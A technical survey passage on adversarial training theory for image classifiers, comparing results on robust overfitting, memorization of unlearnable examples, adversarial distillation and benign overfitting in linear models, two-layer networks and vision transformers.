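The training half of the theorem depends on the restriction on the attack. Li and Li define robust training error over every perturbation within the radius, but they prove it is small only for perturbations along $u$ in the signal patch. Since $\alpha$ is much larger than the length of a noise patch in high dimension, an unrestricted attacker could replace the noise $\xi_i$ with a large negative multiple of itself. The filters that memorized $\xi_i$ would then respond strongly in the wrong direction, and the network would misclassify the training example. The result for new data holds without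 the restriction, because more freedom can only help the attacker.

### Memorization in image networks

Researchers had already studied memorization in adversarially trained networks before the theorem. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, so that a network could fit them only by memorizing. Ordinary PGD training failed to converge. TRADES, a variant whose loss combines a term for clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack, reached nearly 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The networks therefore had enough capacity to memorize attacked images, and PGD training failed because of an optimization problem. Dong and colleagues traced this problem to gradients that change abruptly as the weights change.

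They then made PGD training converge by mixing in the clean loss and gradually shifting weight from it to the loss on attacked images. This mixture has the same form as Li and Li's loss, except that $\lambda$ changes during training. In the TRADES runs, clean training accuracy also began to rise before robust training accuracy. This order matches the theorem, but the network had to memorize even the clean images because their labels were random, whereas Li and Li's network learns a signal that generalizes to new data.

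Dong and colleagues attributed the robust overfitting that occurs with true labels to a minority of hard images. Some images lie so close to another class that a network should not be confident about them under attack, but training on their labels pushes it toward full confidence. Two networks trained from different random starts largely agreed on which images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85. To discourage memorization, Dong and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the network's predictions on attacked images and a running average of its earlier predictions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 52.64% without the penalty and fell to 44.92% by the end of training. With the penalty, it peaked at 55.79% and ended at 54.83%. This supports their explanation, although such a penalty could also help for other reasons.

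Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, asked whether memorizing unusual images helps a network classify similar new ones. They gave each training image a memorization score, which measures how much the chance of classifying it correctly drops when it is left out of standard training. About 40% of CIFAR-100 training images scored above 0.15. A large adversarially trained network, WideResNet-28-10, classified nearly all of these images correctly even under attack. On similar test images, its clean accuracy rose to about 40% during training, but its robust accuracy stayed near 10%.

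This is a small-scale version of the CGRO pattern, but the mechanism must differ from the one in Theorem 5.9. Sample-specific noise can't improve accuracy on new images, so the gain in clean accuracy must come from features that recur, such as the look of a rare kind of bird. The memorization score can't distinguish a rare feature from pure noise, because removing the only training image that contains it has the same effect in both cases.

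Xu and colleagues also found that training on the unusual images lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. A ResNet-18 trained without any of them had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images, compared with 85% and 44% when trained with all of them. They suggest that some unusual images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple, and blur the boundary between the two classes. In Li and Li's data, by contrast, memorizing one example has almost no effect on the others.

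In the most recent test, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Adversarially trained networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when those were in the training set, and 0% when they were not. On the 5,000 easiest images, robust accuracy remained substantial even without training on them. The 0% is partly a result of the selection, since these are the images networks tend to get wrong, but it does show that training on the other 45,000 images taught the network nothing that helped it classify these under attack.

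Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% clean test accuracy, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images reached only 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% from the easiest. The 8.68% robust accuracy is below the 10% expected from random guessing. The hard images therefore contain features that generalize to new clean images, but adversarial training could hardly use them.

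Removing the 10,000 hardest images took away a fifth of the full training set, yet robust test accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. This is good evidence that fitting these images reduces robustness, but the effect is small. Lee and colleagues explain it with a linear model in which hard examples have no robust feature, only weak features and a "memorization feature" that is strong in training data and weak in new data. They assume this change in strength, whereas in Li and Li's model the difference between training and new data follows from how the network fits the noise.

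Perturbation size matters in real networks too. Dong and colleagues saw no robust overfitting at small radii, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is milder at 2/255 than at larger radii. Lee and colleagues found that both the memorization of hard images and the benefit of removing them grow with the radius. These results agree with the theorem's dependence on a strong attack, though a perturbation of 8/255 removes far less than 90% of what distinguishes a cat from a truck.

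In Li and Li's theorem, every example has the same signal strength, and the network memorizes all of them. The image networks in the studies mostly memorize the hard examples, and they classify many of the others robustly without having trained on them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* keeps Li and Li's restricted training attack, but its data include a minority of hard examples whose robust feature the network cannot represent.

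## Training examples the network cannot learn robustly

In Li and Li's theorem, adversarial training memorizes every example because the attack removes nearly all of the signal. Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung give a different cause of memorization in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In their model, the attack leaves most of the signal in place, but there are a few training examples the network cannot learn robustly, so it memorizes them. Memorizing these few makes the network fail on new data under attack, even though it learns the robust feature in all the other examples.

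### Finding the unlearnable images

For each of four architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each. Two of the methods were PGD training and TRADES, and the other four used labels from a network that was already robust. Lee and Chung evaluated each network at the epoch where its robust test accuracy peaked, before robust overfitting set in, and attacked every training image with ten-step PGD. They call an image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly, which leaves many images in neither group.

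| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The number of unlearnable images falls as the networks get larger, so Lee and Chung conclude that the limit lies in the network rather than in faulty images. But the networks were trained on these images, and a large network can also lower the count by memorizing some of them. The counts for single methods suggest that some of this memorization happens before the peak. With WideResNet-34-10, the ten networks taught by one robust model all failed on the same 9,682 images, while the ten taught by another all failed on only 2,579. Changing the labels does not increase a network's capacity, so early memorization probably explains at least part of the difference.

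The number of unlearnable images depends as much on the perturbation radius as on the architecture. For ResNet-18, 38 images are unlearnable at a radius of 2/255, 642 at 4/255, and 7,865 at 10/255.

Lee and Chung then tested whether a network learns anything useful from the unlearnable images. They shuffled the labels of these images, left all other labels correct, and ran ordinary PGD training on a ResNet-18. The network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the images with shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the true labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy was much lower. This is the best evidence in the paper that the network fits the unlearnable images by memorizing them, because their true labels helped robust test accuracy no more than shuffled labels did.

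Under PGD training, the network lost 10.21% of test images to robust overfitting, meaning it classified them correctly under attack at peak robust accuracy but not at the end of training. The final network still classified over 95% of these images correctly without an attack, but almost none under attack at the full radius. It kept its clean accuracy on most of these images but lost the margin that had protected them from attack, which is the CGRO pattern.

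### A feature the network cannot see

The theoretical model is a variant of Li and Li's two-class patch data. Each input has one signal patch, and the signal depends on the kind of example:

$$x_{\text{signal}} = \begin{cases} \alpha\, y\, u & \text{learnable example} \\ \alpha\, y\, v & \text{unlearnable example} \end{cases}$$

The other patches are Gaussian noise, perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. Unlike the weak $v$ of the earlier models, $v$ here is a robust feature exactly as strong as $u$. The network has the same cubic activation as before, but Lee and Chung constrain every filter to satisfy $\langle w_r, v\rangle = 0$ throughout training. The network's output on an unlearnable example therefore depends only on the noise.

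The loss uses only attacked examples, as in ordinary PGD training. The training attack may change only the signal patch, as in Li and Li's proof. The radius $\epsilon$ is a small fraction of $\alpha$ but much larger than the noise in any single coordinate. The theorem measures test error only on learnable inputs, where a classifier that relied on $u$ alone would withstand every allowed attack.

Theorem 4.7 compares two training sets. On both, with high probability, some filter's alignment with $u$ reaches order $1/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors, so the network learns the robust feature.

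If every training example is learnable, the filters' responses to the training noise stay at about their initial size, and robust test error goes to zero. If the training set contains a few unlearnable examples, the network memorizes the noise of at least one of them, and robust test error is at least $1/2 - o(1)$.

### The gradient left over after the signal is learned

The proof compares how long each example's contribution to the filters' gradient stays large. As in Li and Li's proof, a filter's alignment with the noise of example $i$ grows at a rate proportional to $g_i = 1/(1+e^{\text{margin}_i})$, where $\text{margin}_i$ is the margin on the attacked example. Every $g_i$ starts near one half. The noise alignment becomes large only if $g_i$ stays near one half for about $N/(\eta\sigma_0\sigma^3 d^{3/2})$ steps, where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights.

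A learnable example stops contributing much to the gradient long before then. The alignment with $u$ starts growing rapidly after about $1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0)$ steps, so the margins of all the learnable examples grow together and their $g_i$ shrink. Lee and Chung prove that, however long training continues, the sum of $g_i$ over the remaining steps is at most of order $1/(\eta\alpha^2)$, ignoring logarithms. This sum is too small to make the noise alignments grow.

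Learning $u$ does not change the margin of an unlearnable example. That margin comes entirely from noise and stays close to zero, so $g_i$ stays close to one half. Each step adds a little more of the example's noise to the filters, always in the direction that raises the margin, until the network fits the example by memorizing it.

Dividing the two times gives the head start of the signal:

$$\frac{N/(\eta\sigma_0\sigma^3d^{3/2})}{1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0)} = N\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma\sqrt d}\Big)^3.$$

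The theorem requires this ratio to be large. With many training examples, it can be large even if a signal patch is shorter than a noise patch. In the paper's simulation, with 200 examples, a signal of length 5 and noise patches of length about 4, the ratio is about 390. By the same kind of estimate as for the earlier simulations, the network should start learning the signal quickly after about 30 steps and the noise after several thousand. Training in the simulation lasted 4,000 steps.

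### How one memorized patch breaks new inputs

Lee and Chung's attacker, unlike Li and Li's, cannot remove most of the signal. Instead, it writes a noise patch memorized from a training example into the noise patches of the new input, with the sign that favors the wrong class. The filters that memorized this patch respond as strongly as they did to the training example, and their response can outweigh the signal.

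A small radius is enough in the simulation because small shifts to many coordinates add up. The noise has standard deviation 0.4 in each of 100 coordinates, so a noise patch has squared length of about 16, and the absolute values of its coordinates sum to about 32. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.5$ can shift every coordinate of a patch by 0.5, matching the sign of the memorized patch's coordinate. This changes the inner product with the memorized patch by about $0.5 \times 32 = 16$, as much as adding the whole memorized patch would.

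Suppose the memorized patch contributes $V$ to the margin of its own training example, and the signal contributes $S$ to the margin of a clean new input. Each input has three noise patches, so the attacker can subtract about $3V$ from the margin. Attacking the signal patch only reduces the signal from 5 to 4.5, which leaves $0.9^3 = 73\%$ of $S$. The margin under attack is about $0.73S - 3V$, so the network fails once $V$ exceeds about a quarter of $S$.

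The one half in the theorem comes from a symmetry argument. The proof splits the effect of the noise patches into a part that almost always favors the wrong class and a part that is equally likely to favor either class. It counts only the half of inputs on which the second part does not help the network, so the actual error may be higher.

Clean inputs do not contain the memorized patch, so memorizing it should not reduce clean accuracy, although the theorem does not cover this. This would be an advantage over Li and Li's theorem, where clean accuracy depends on including clean examples in the loss.

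### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarial distillation is a form of adversarial training in which a new network, the student, learns from the predictions of a robust network, the teacher. The student still trains on attacked examples, but its target is a soft label, which gives the teacher's probabilities for all the classes, such as 70% cat and 20% dog, instead of a hard label, such as "cat". The usual purpose is to give a small network some of the robustness of a large one.

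The results depend heavily on the teacher, and the most robust teachers are often poor ones. To explain this, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Sample-Wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, had already pointed to transfer, the share of adversarial examples made against the student that also fool the teacher. They argued that the capacity gap between teacher and student is not a full explanation. The newer paper proposes that an underlying cause is some teachers' confidence about examples the student cannot learn.

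For two classes, let $p$ be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class, and let $m$ be the student's margin on the attacked example. The distillation loss is

$$p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m),$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic loss. Gradient descent pushes the margin up in proportion to

$$p - \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

With $p = 1$ this equals $g_i$, so a fully confident teacher has the same effect as a hard label. With $p = 1/2$ the push is zero when the margin is zero. If the student starts to memorize the example and its margin rises to 1, the push becomes $0.5 - 0.73 = -0.23$, which drives the margin back down.

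Theorem 4.8 applies this to two teachers that are confident and correct on the learnable examples and don't rely on noise. One teacher uses only $u$, so it gives each class a probability of one half on every unlearnable example. Its student learns $u$, the student's responses to noise stay near their initial size, and its robust test error goes to zero. The other teacher also uses $v$ and is confident about the unlearnable examples. Its student learns $u$ too, but then memorizes noise, and its robust test error is at least $1/2 - o(1)$, as with hard labels.

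The confident teacher classifies at least as well as the other teacher, and it can use a feature that the other does not. It does harm only because the student cannot detect that feature.

The guarantee for the unsure teacher covers a limited number of training steps because the student's margin on an unlearnable example is never exactly zero, and the proof allows for the largest drift this could cause. The limit is still well beyond the time at which a student of the confident teacher memorizes noise.

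### Tests on CIFAR-10

Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks on these sets with PGD training and with two teachers, one confident and one unsure. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell under PGD training and under the confident teacher, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened. With the unsure teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. This student's robust training accuracy leveled off below 100%, which is consistent with it not fitting the unlearnable images.

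They also trained students on the full dataset with five distillation methods, using one teacher with low uncertainty and one with high uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the teacher's predictions on attacked unlearnable images. Entropy is zero if the teacher puts all its probability on one class, and about 2.30 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten classes.

| | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
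|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's own accuracy under AutoAttack | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Students' clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Students' accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Students' robust training minus robust test accuracy | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |
| Students' drop from peak robust test accuracy | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

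The student figures are averages over the five methods. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Even the unsure teacher's worst student reached 48.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.91% for the confident teacher's best student.

Across 19 public robust networks used as teachers, the teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy. The teacher's robust accuracy did not predict the student's. For instance, the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that leads RobustBench produced a ResNet-18 student with 44.39% robust accuracy, while a much less robust teacher produced one with 55.47%.

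The choice of teacher also matters less when fewer images are unlearnable. The students of the least and most confident of four teachers differed by 13.6 points in robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, but by less than one point at 2/255, where only 38 images are unlearnable. This agrees with the theory, although any method that reduces robust overfitting should matter less at a radius where there is little overfitting.

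These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the teacher's uncertainty about unlearnable images. A teacher with uncertain predictions on those images may give softer labels on all images, which could reduce overfitting in other ways. A more direct test would soften one confident teacher's labels only on the unlearnable images.

A self-distillation experiment comes closer by keeping the architecture fixed. Lee and Chung took two teachers from one run of PGD training on a ResNet-18, one from the epoch of peak robust accuracy and one from the end. A new ResNet-18 overfitted less with the early teacher and more with the late one. This supports the idea that confident labels cause memorization. But the late teacher has the same architecture as the student, so it cannot have learned features that the student is unable to represent. Its confidence about the hard images more likely came from memorizing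 them, which the theorem rules out for both of the teachers it considers.

### Where the model departs from the experiments

The theorem assumes that the network cannot represent $v$ and does not derive this from the network's size or from training. In the model, this limitation holds at every perturbation radius, but a ResNet-18 fails consistently on 5,217 images at 8/255 and on 38 at 2/255, which suggests that the limitation explains only some of the failures. A simpler explanation for the difference is that many of the images have a robust feature that the network can represent but that is too weak to survive a larger perturbation. Such an example would also keep its gradient after the network had learned $u$, so the rest of the argument could still apply.

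The theorem also allows far fewer unlearnable examples than appear in the experiments. Its limit is $\log d$ divided by a large constant. For CIFAR-10, with $d = 3072$, $\log d$ is about 8, while the experiments involve thousands of unlearnable images. The proof also requires $d$ to exceed a multiple of $N^2$, so that the noise vectors of different examples barely overlap. The paper's simulation uses $d = 100$ and $N^2 = 40{,}000$, which does not meet this condition, but it still shows the predicted pattern, so the mechanism seems to hold under broader conditions than the proof covers.

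In the theorem, a few unlearnable examples raise robust test error from nearly zero to at least one half. On CIFAR-10 the increase is much smaller and grows gradually with the number of such examples. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest training images, about twice as many as a ResNet-18 cannot learn robustly, robust accuracy rose by less than two points. Most of the robust error on CIFAR-10 must therefore have another source.

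## When an overfitted network is still robust on new data

In Lee and Chung's model, memorizing a handful of examples is enough to ruin a network's robustness. The linear classifiers of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, fit even wrongly labeled examples and stay nearly as robust on new data as any model could be. Theorists call this benign overfitting, and others have since proved it for neural networks. Whether it happens depends largely on how long the signal is compared with the noise. In the patch model, the signal-to-noise ratio is

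$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma\sqrt d},$$

the length of the signal patch divided by the typical length of a noise patch. For the Gaussian mixture $x = y\mu + \xi$ with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, it is $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$.

### How a linear classifier can fit wrong labels and stay robust

The first step of gradient descent shows why this is possible. Training starts from zero weights, where an attack has no effect, so the weights after the first step are a multiple of $\theta = \sum_i y_i x_i$.

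Suppose there are $N = 100$ training examples in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, the signal $\mu$ has length 8, and 10 of the labels are wrong. The 90 correct examples each add $\mu$ to $\theta$ and the 10 wrong ones each subtract it, which leaves $80\mu$, a vector of length 640. The 100 noise vectors each have length 100 and are nearly perpendicular, so their sum has length about 1,000. The length of $\theta$ is then about 1,190, and an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can lower the output for the correct label by about $1{,}190\,\epsilon$.

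| Input | Output from the signal | Output from the noise | Attack it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example with a wrong label | −5,120 | about 10,000 | 4.1 |
| New example | 5,120 | 0, give or take 1,190 | 4.3 |

The classifier fits the wrong labels because each example's own noise outweighs the signal. It also gets new examples right, because their noise barely overlaps with the noise it has memorized. Memorization does have a price. A classifier pointing exactly along $\mu$ would withstand attacks up to size 8, and the memorized noise cuts this almost in half. If we ignore the wrong labels, the same calculation gives a general breaking radius of

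$$\|\mu\|\sqrt{\frac{N\,\text{SNR}^2}{1 + N\,\text{SNR}^2}}.$$

When $N\,\text{SNR}^2$ is large, memorization costs almost nothing, and when it is small, most of the robustness is gone.

Chen and colleagues require $d$ to exceed a multiple of $N\|\mu\|^2$, so that the classifier can fit the wrong labels, and a multiple of $N^2\log N$, so that the noise vectors hardly overlap. The perturbation radius must stay below a fixed constant. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the adversarial risk then approaches the rate of wrong labels if $\|\mu\|$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$ but no faster than $\sqrt d$. The power $1/4$ comes from the breaking radius, which is proportional to $\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt d$ when $N$ is fixed and $N\,\text{SNR}^2$ is small.

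The simulations used 50 training examples with 10% wrong labels and up to about 2,500 dimensions. When the signal length $\|\mu\|$ was $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, the adversarial risk fell steadily toward 10% as the dimension grew. When it was $d^{0.2}$, the risk dipped and then rose. Training error was zero in every case. However, the attacks were weak. Their $\ell_2$ radius was 0.1, about 1% of the signal length of 10.5 that $d^{0.3}$ gives at $d = 2{,}500$.

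### Two-layer networks

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) extended the result to two-layer networks with a fixed output layer. It also criticized the linear proof for never showing that robust training error is small. This gap seems easy to close for long training, since the linear classifier converges to the one with the largest adversarial margin, which is positive whenever the perturbation radius is smaller than the margin of the data.

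Their data are again a noisy mixture, with a share $\beta$ of wrong labels that must stay below a small constant. The errors need not be independent of one another. The training attack can be as long as the signal itself. After enough steps, the network classifies every training example correctly under attack, wrong labels included. With $c$ and $C$ constant, its robust test error is at most

$$\beta + 2\exp\!\Big(-c\,\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\text{SNR}}{C} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big),$$

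provided that the quantity in the inner brackets is not negative. As in the linear case, no classifier can do better than $\beta$.

The same bound holds for smooth and non-smooth activations, but under different conditions. A smooth activation must have a slope that never falls below some positive constant, as in a smoothed leaky ReLU, and $\|\mu\|^4$ must exceed a multiple of $d$. For non-smooth activations, which include plain ReLU, the width must be at least of order $\log N$ and, up to logarithmic factors, $\|\mu\|^2$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{d/N}$.

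The guarantee covers much weaker attacks at test time than in training. Like Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues assume that $d$ is at least $CN\|\mu\|^2$, so $N\,\text{SNR}^2$ is at most $1/C$. The largest test-time attack the guarantee covers is then $C^{-3/2}$ times the signal length, or about 3% of it if $C$ were 10.

The proof depends on the examples being fitted at a similar pace. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient weights $g_i = 1/(1+e^{\text{margin}_i})$ of any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so a small share of wrongly labeled examples cannot dominate the updates. The weights stay close because every example is fitted mainly through its own noise, and the noise vectors all have about the same length. In Lee and Chung's model, by contrast, the unlearnable examples still have large weights after the other examples' weights have shrunk.

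In simulations with 100 training examples and 10% wrong labels, a ReLU network reached 100% robust training accuracy. At $d = 1{,}000$, with a signal of length 5 and a perturbation radius of 0.5, robust test error converged to about 10%. Weaker signals, higher dimensions and larger radii all increased this error, and experiments on MNIST showed the same trends. The theorem requires $d$ to exceed $N^2\log N$, about 46,000 here, but the simulations went no higher than 18,000, so benign overfitting seems to occur at dimensions well below those the proof covers.

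Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only this kind of data and limited attacks, so they see no conflict with the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in image networks. In Li and Li's memorization theorem, by contrast, the attack removes nearly the whole signal.

### A simplified vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention. For each patch, it computes weights that add up to one and uses them to average all the patches. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one attention layer followed by a fixed linear output. Training adjusts the matrices that set the attention weights and the matrix that transforms the patches before averaging.

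Each input has $M$ patches. One is the signal and the others are Gaussian noise. The two classes have perpendicular signal vectors of equal length $\alpha$, and the attacker can move every patch by up to $\epsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm. What the network learns depends on the radius, where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in which attention compares patches:

| Radius | What happens | Condition on $N\,\text{SNR}^2$ |
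|---|---|---|
| Up to order $\alpha/\log d_h$ | Training stays close to clean training, and attention focuses on the signal patch | At least a constant |
| Between that and order $\alpha$ | Attention stays uniform, so the network is in effect linear and takes $M$ times as long to train | At least of order 1 divided by the target training loss |
| $\alpha$ or more | Every classifier has robust error of at least 25% | None is sufficient |

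In the first two ranges, training reaches its target loss under attack, and the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\Big)^2\Big).$$

The linear calculation explains this form. When $N\,\text{SNR}^2$ is large, the breaking radius is close to the signal length $\alpha$, so an attack of size $\epsilon$ leaves a margin of $\alpha - \epsilon$. The exponent is the squared margin divided by the noise variance $\sigma^2$, since $d\,\text{SNR}^2 = \alpha^2/\sigma^2$.

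The exponent shrinks quickly as the radius grows. The last column of this table gives the bound when the exponent without an attack is 20.

| $\epsilon/\alpha$ | Share of the exponent left | Bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.00000009 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The last row only shows what the formula gives, because the theorem can't hold at that radius. The two signal vectors are $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ apart, so no classifier can withstand attacks larger than half that distance, about $0.71\alpha$. Yet with a much larger $d\,\text{SNR}^2$, the formula would still give a tiny error at $0.9\alpha$. The theorem allows radii "of order $\alpha$", so the constant hidden in that phrase must be below 0.71.

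The limit on $\epsilon$ must be even lower in the linear regime. With uniform attention, the output is an average over all $M$ patches. Only one patch carries the signal, but an attacker can push all of them toward the wrong class. The network then fails at $\epsilon = \alpha/(\sqrt2 M)$, which is $0.35\alpha$ for two patches and $0.044\alpha$ for sixteen. One lemma in the proof includes this factor of $M$, but the next omits it because the theorem treats $M$ as a constant.

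This may explain a result that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the third range. They trained networks on two-patch data at three radii. At $0.02\alpha$, attention concentrated on the signal patch. At $0.1\alpha$, it stayed close to uniform, but the training loss still fell to zero. At $0.5\alpha$, the training loss did not fall, although their impossibility result applies only from $\alpha$ upward. A network with uniform attention can't fit the attacked examples beyond $0.35\alpha$, but one that attended only to the signal patch might have.

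The paper's main simulation used inputs of 16 patches with 1,024 numbers each, 2 to 22 training examples, SNR from 0.16 to 16, and a radius of $0.05\alpha$. A boundary of the form $N\,\text{SNR}^2 = \text{constant}$ separated high from low robust accuracy. With a constant of 1, the boundary would be at an SNR of 0.21 for 22 examples and 0.71 for 2 examples. A network with uniform attention would fail at this radius, so the high robust accuracy must come from attention to the signal patch.

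For the tests on real images, they scaled each image to the same length and added varying amounts of Gaussian noise. Clean and robust accuracy rose with more images and less noise on all three datasets:

| Data | Training images | Radius as a share of image length |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 to 6,000 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 to 1,000 | 10% |

The same pattern appeared in a full-size pretrained transformer when only its last attention layer was trained. This result agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, since more data and less noise should help almost any method.

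The theorem also assumes data with no wrong labels. Wang and colleagues reserve the term benign overfitting for data that no classifier in the class under study can predict almost perfectly. The signal alone is enough to fit every training example in the transformer's data, so the result is closer to a proof that adversarial training learns the robust feature than to a proof of benign overfitting.

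### Fitting noise in linear regression

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, reach the opposite conclusion for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The true function is linear with weights of bounded length, so a small attack changes its value only a little. The training labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. There are more weights than examples, so many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Hao and Zhang study the shortest one, $\hat\theta$, which gradient descent finds when started at zero.

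An attack of size $\epsilon$ can change the prediction by $\epsilon\|\hat\theta\|$, so robustness depends on the length of $\hat\theta$. In their data, inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very little in a great many others. Let $s$ be the total variance of the weak directions. The part of a training input in those directions has squared length of about $s$ and is nearly perpendicular to the corresponding part of any other input. To fit an error $\xi_i$ in one training value, the model adds a multiple of that part with squared length $\xi_i^2/s$. Over $N$ examples this adds up to

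$$\|\hat\theta\|^2 \gtrsim \frac{N\sigma^2}{s}.$$

Theorem 1 assumes $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $s/N$. As $N$ grows, the clean error beyond the unavoidable noise goes to zero, but the error under attack goes to infinity for every fixed attack radius. Without noise in the training values, $\hat\theta$ is a projection of the true weights and is never longer than they are, so the growth in error under attack comes entirely from fitting noise. Hao and Zhang prove a similar result for wide networks in the lazy regime.

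A simple example shows how more data can make things worse. Suppose one coordinate with variance 1 determines the true value, a million irrelevant coordinates have variance 0.00001 each, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. Then $s = 10$, and we can estimate both kinds of error by hand.

| Fit | Clean error beyond the noise | Change from an attack of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 examples, exact fit | 0.017 | 0.33 |
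| 10,000 examples, exact fit | 0.010 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 examples, ridge penalty | 0.001 | 0.14 |

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, so the model no longer fits every value exactly. In this example, it removes nearly all of the problem. Hao and Zhang's Theorem 2 covers data where it can't because the variances and the true weights both fall off slowly. On such data, any ridge penalty that keeps the attacked error bounded makes the clean error much larger than the exact fit's. The clean error might still go to zero, but more slowly, so the trade-off is milder than their summary that the two errors "cannot both be small at the same time".

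The shortest exact fit is only one of many, and another might be more robust. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, rule this out when the true function is only assumed to be smooth. An attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training point, where any exact fit reproduces that point's noise. More data puts more training points within reach, which they call the curse of sample size. With inputs spread evenly over a square of side 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.05, an attacker can reach about one of 100 training points, or about 100 of 10,000. An attacker who can reach 100 points can choose the one with the largest error, which for Gaussian noise is typically 2.7 standard deviations. In ten dimensions, the same radius covers only one part in ten billion of the space, so this argument is weak for photographs, which have far more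 dimensions.

Adversarial training can also produce Hao and Zhang's fragile fit. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the shortest exact fit minimizes the adversarial training loss if and only if the attack radius is below a threshold that can be computed from the data. In the example above, the threshold is roughly 0.12 with 100 examples and 0.008 with 10,000. Training against attacks of size 0.1 would therefore typically leave the fit to 100 examples unchanged, but with 10,000 examples it would give a model that no longer fits every value exactly. Hao and Zhang's theorem therefore does not show that adversarial training at a fixed radius becomes fragile as the data grow.

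### Long and short noise vectors

Hao and Zhang reconcile their result with that of Chen and colleagues by pointing to the low noise level in the classification data. The noise level here is the label noise relative to $s/N$. In the mixture data, $s$ is the dimension $d$, which exceeds $N^2\log N$, so $N\sigma^2/s$ is tiny even if 10% of the labels are wrong. The longer the noise vector, the less the model has to change its weights to fit a wrong label.

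Long noise vectors would normally obscure the signal. Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting the signal grow with the dimension. Hao and Zhang keep the true weights and the strongest directions bounded in their main examples, so $s/N$ must go to zero for the clean error to vanish. Any constant amount of label noise is then much larger than $s/N$, and the fit becomes fragile.

The mixture data also vary equally in every direction, so weak $\ell_2$ attacks barely increase the error of an accurate linear classifier. If such a classifier gets 1% of correctly labeled Gaussian inputs wrong, an attack of size 0.1, the radius in Chen and colleagues' simulation, raises its error only to 1.3%, because the noise in ordinary inputs moves the output ten times as much. In the regression example, by contrast, each irrelevant coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.003, so an attack can move inputs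 along the memorized noise much further than they vary naturally.

Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs vary much more in some directions than in others and are closer in this respect to Hao and Zhang's data. Chen and colleagues tested whether the mixture assumption matters by fitting a Gaussian mixture to CIFAR-10 and keeping only the images that were likely under it. In adversarial training, a ResNet-18 overfitted much less on these images than on the full set, and the overfitting was essentially benign when the task was only to tell airplanes from automobiles. But the filter also removes unusual images, and Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images improves robust accuracy even when they are chosen without reference to a mixture.

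## What decides between robust learning and memorization

The theorems on adversarial training have different conclusions even though their networks are small and their data look similar. The table compares five of them. The "weak component" is anything besides the strong signal that a network could use to fit the training examples.

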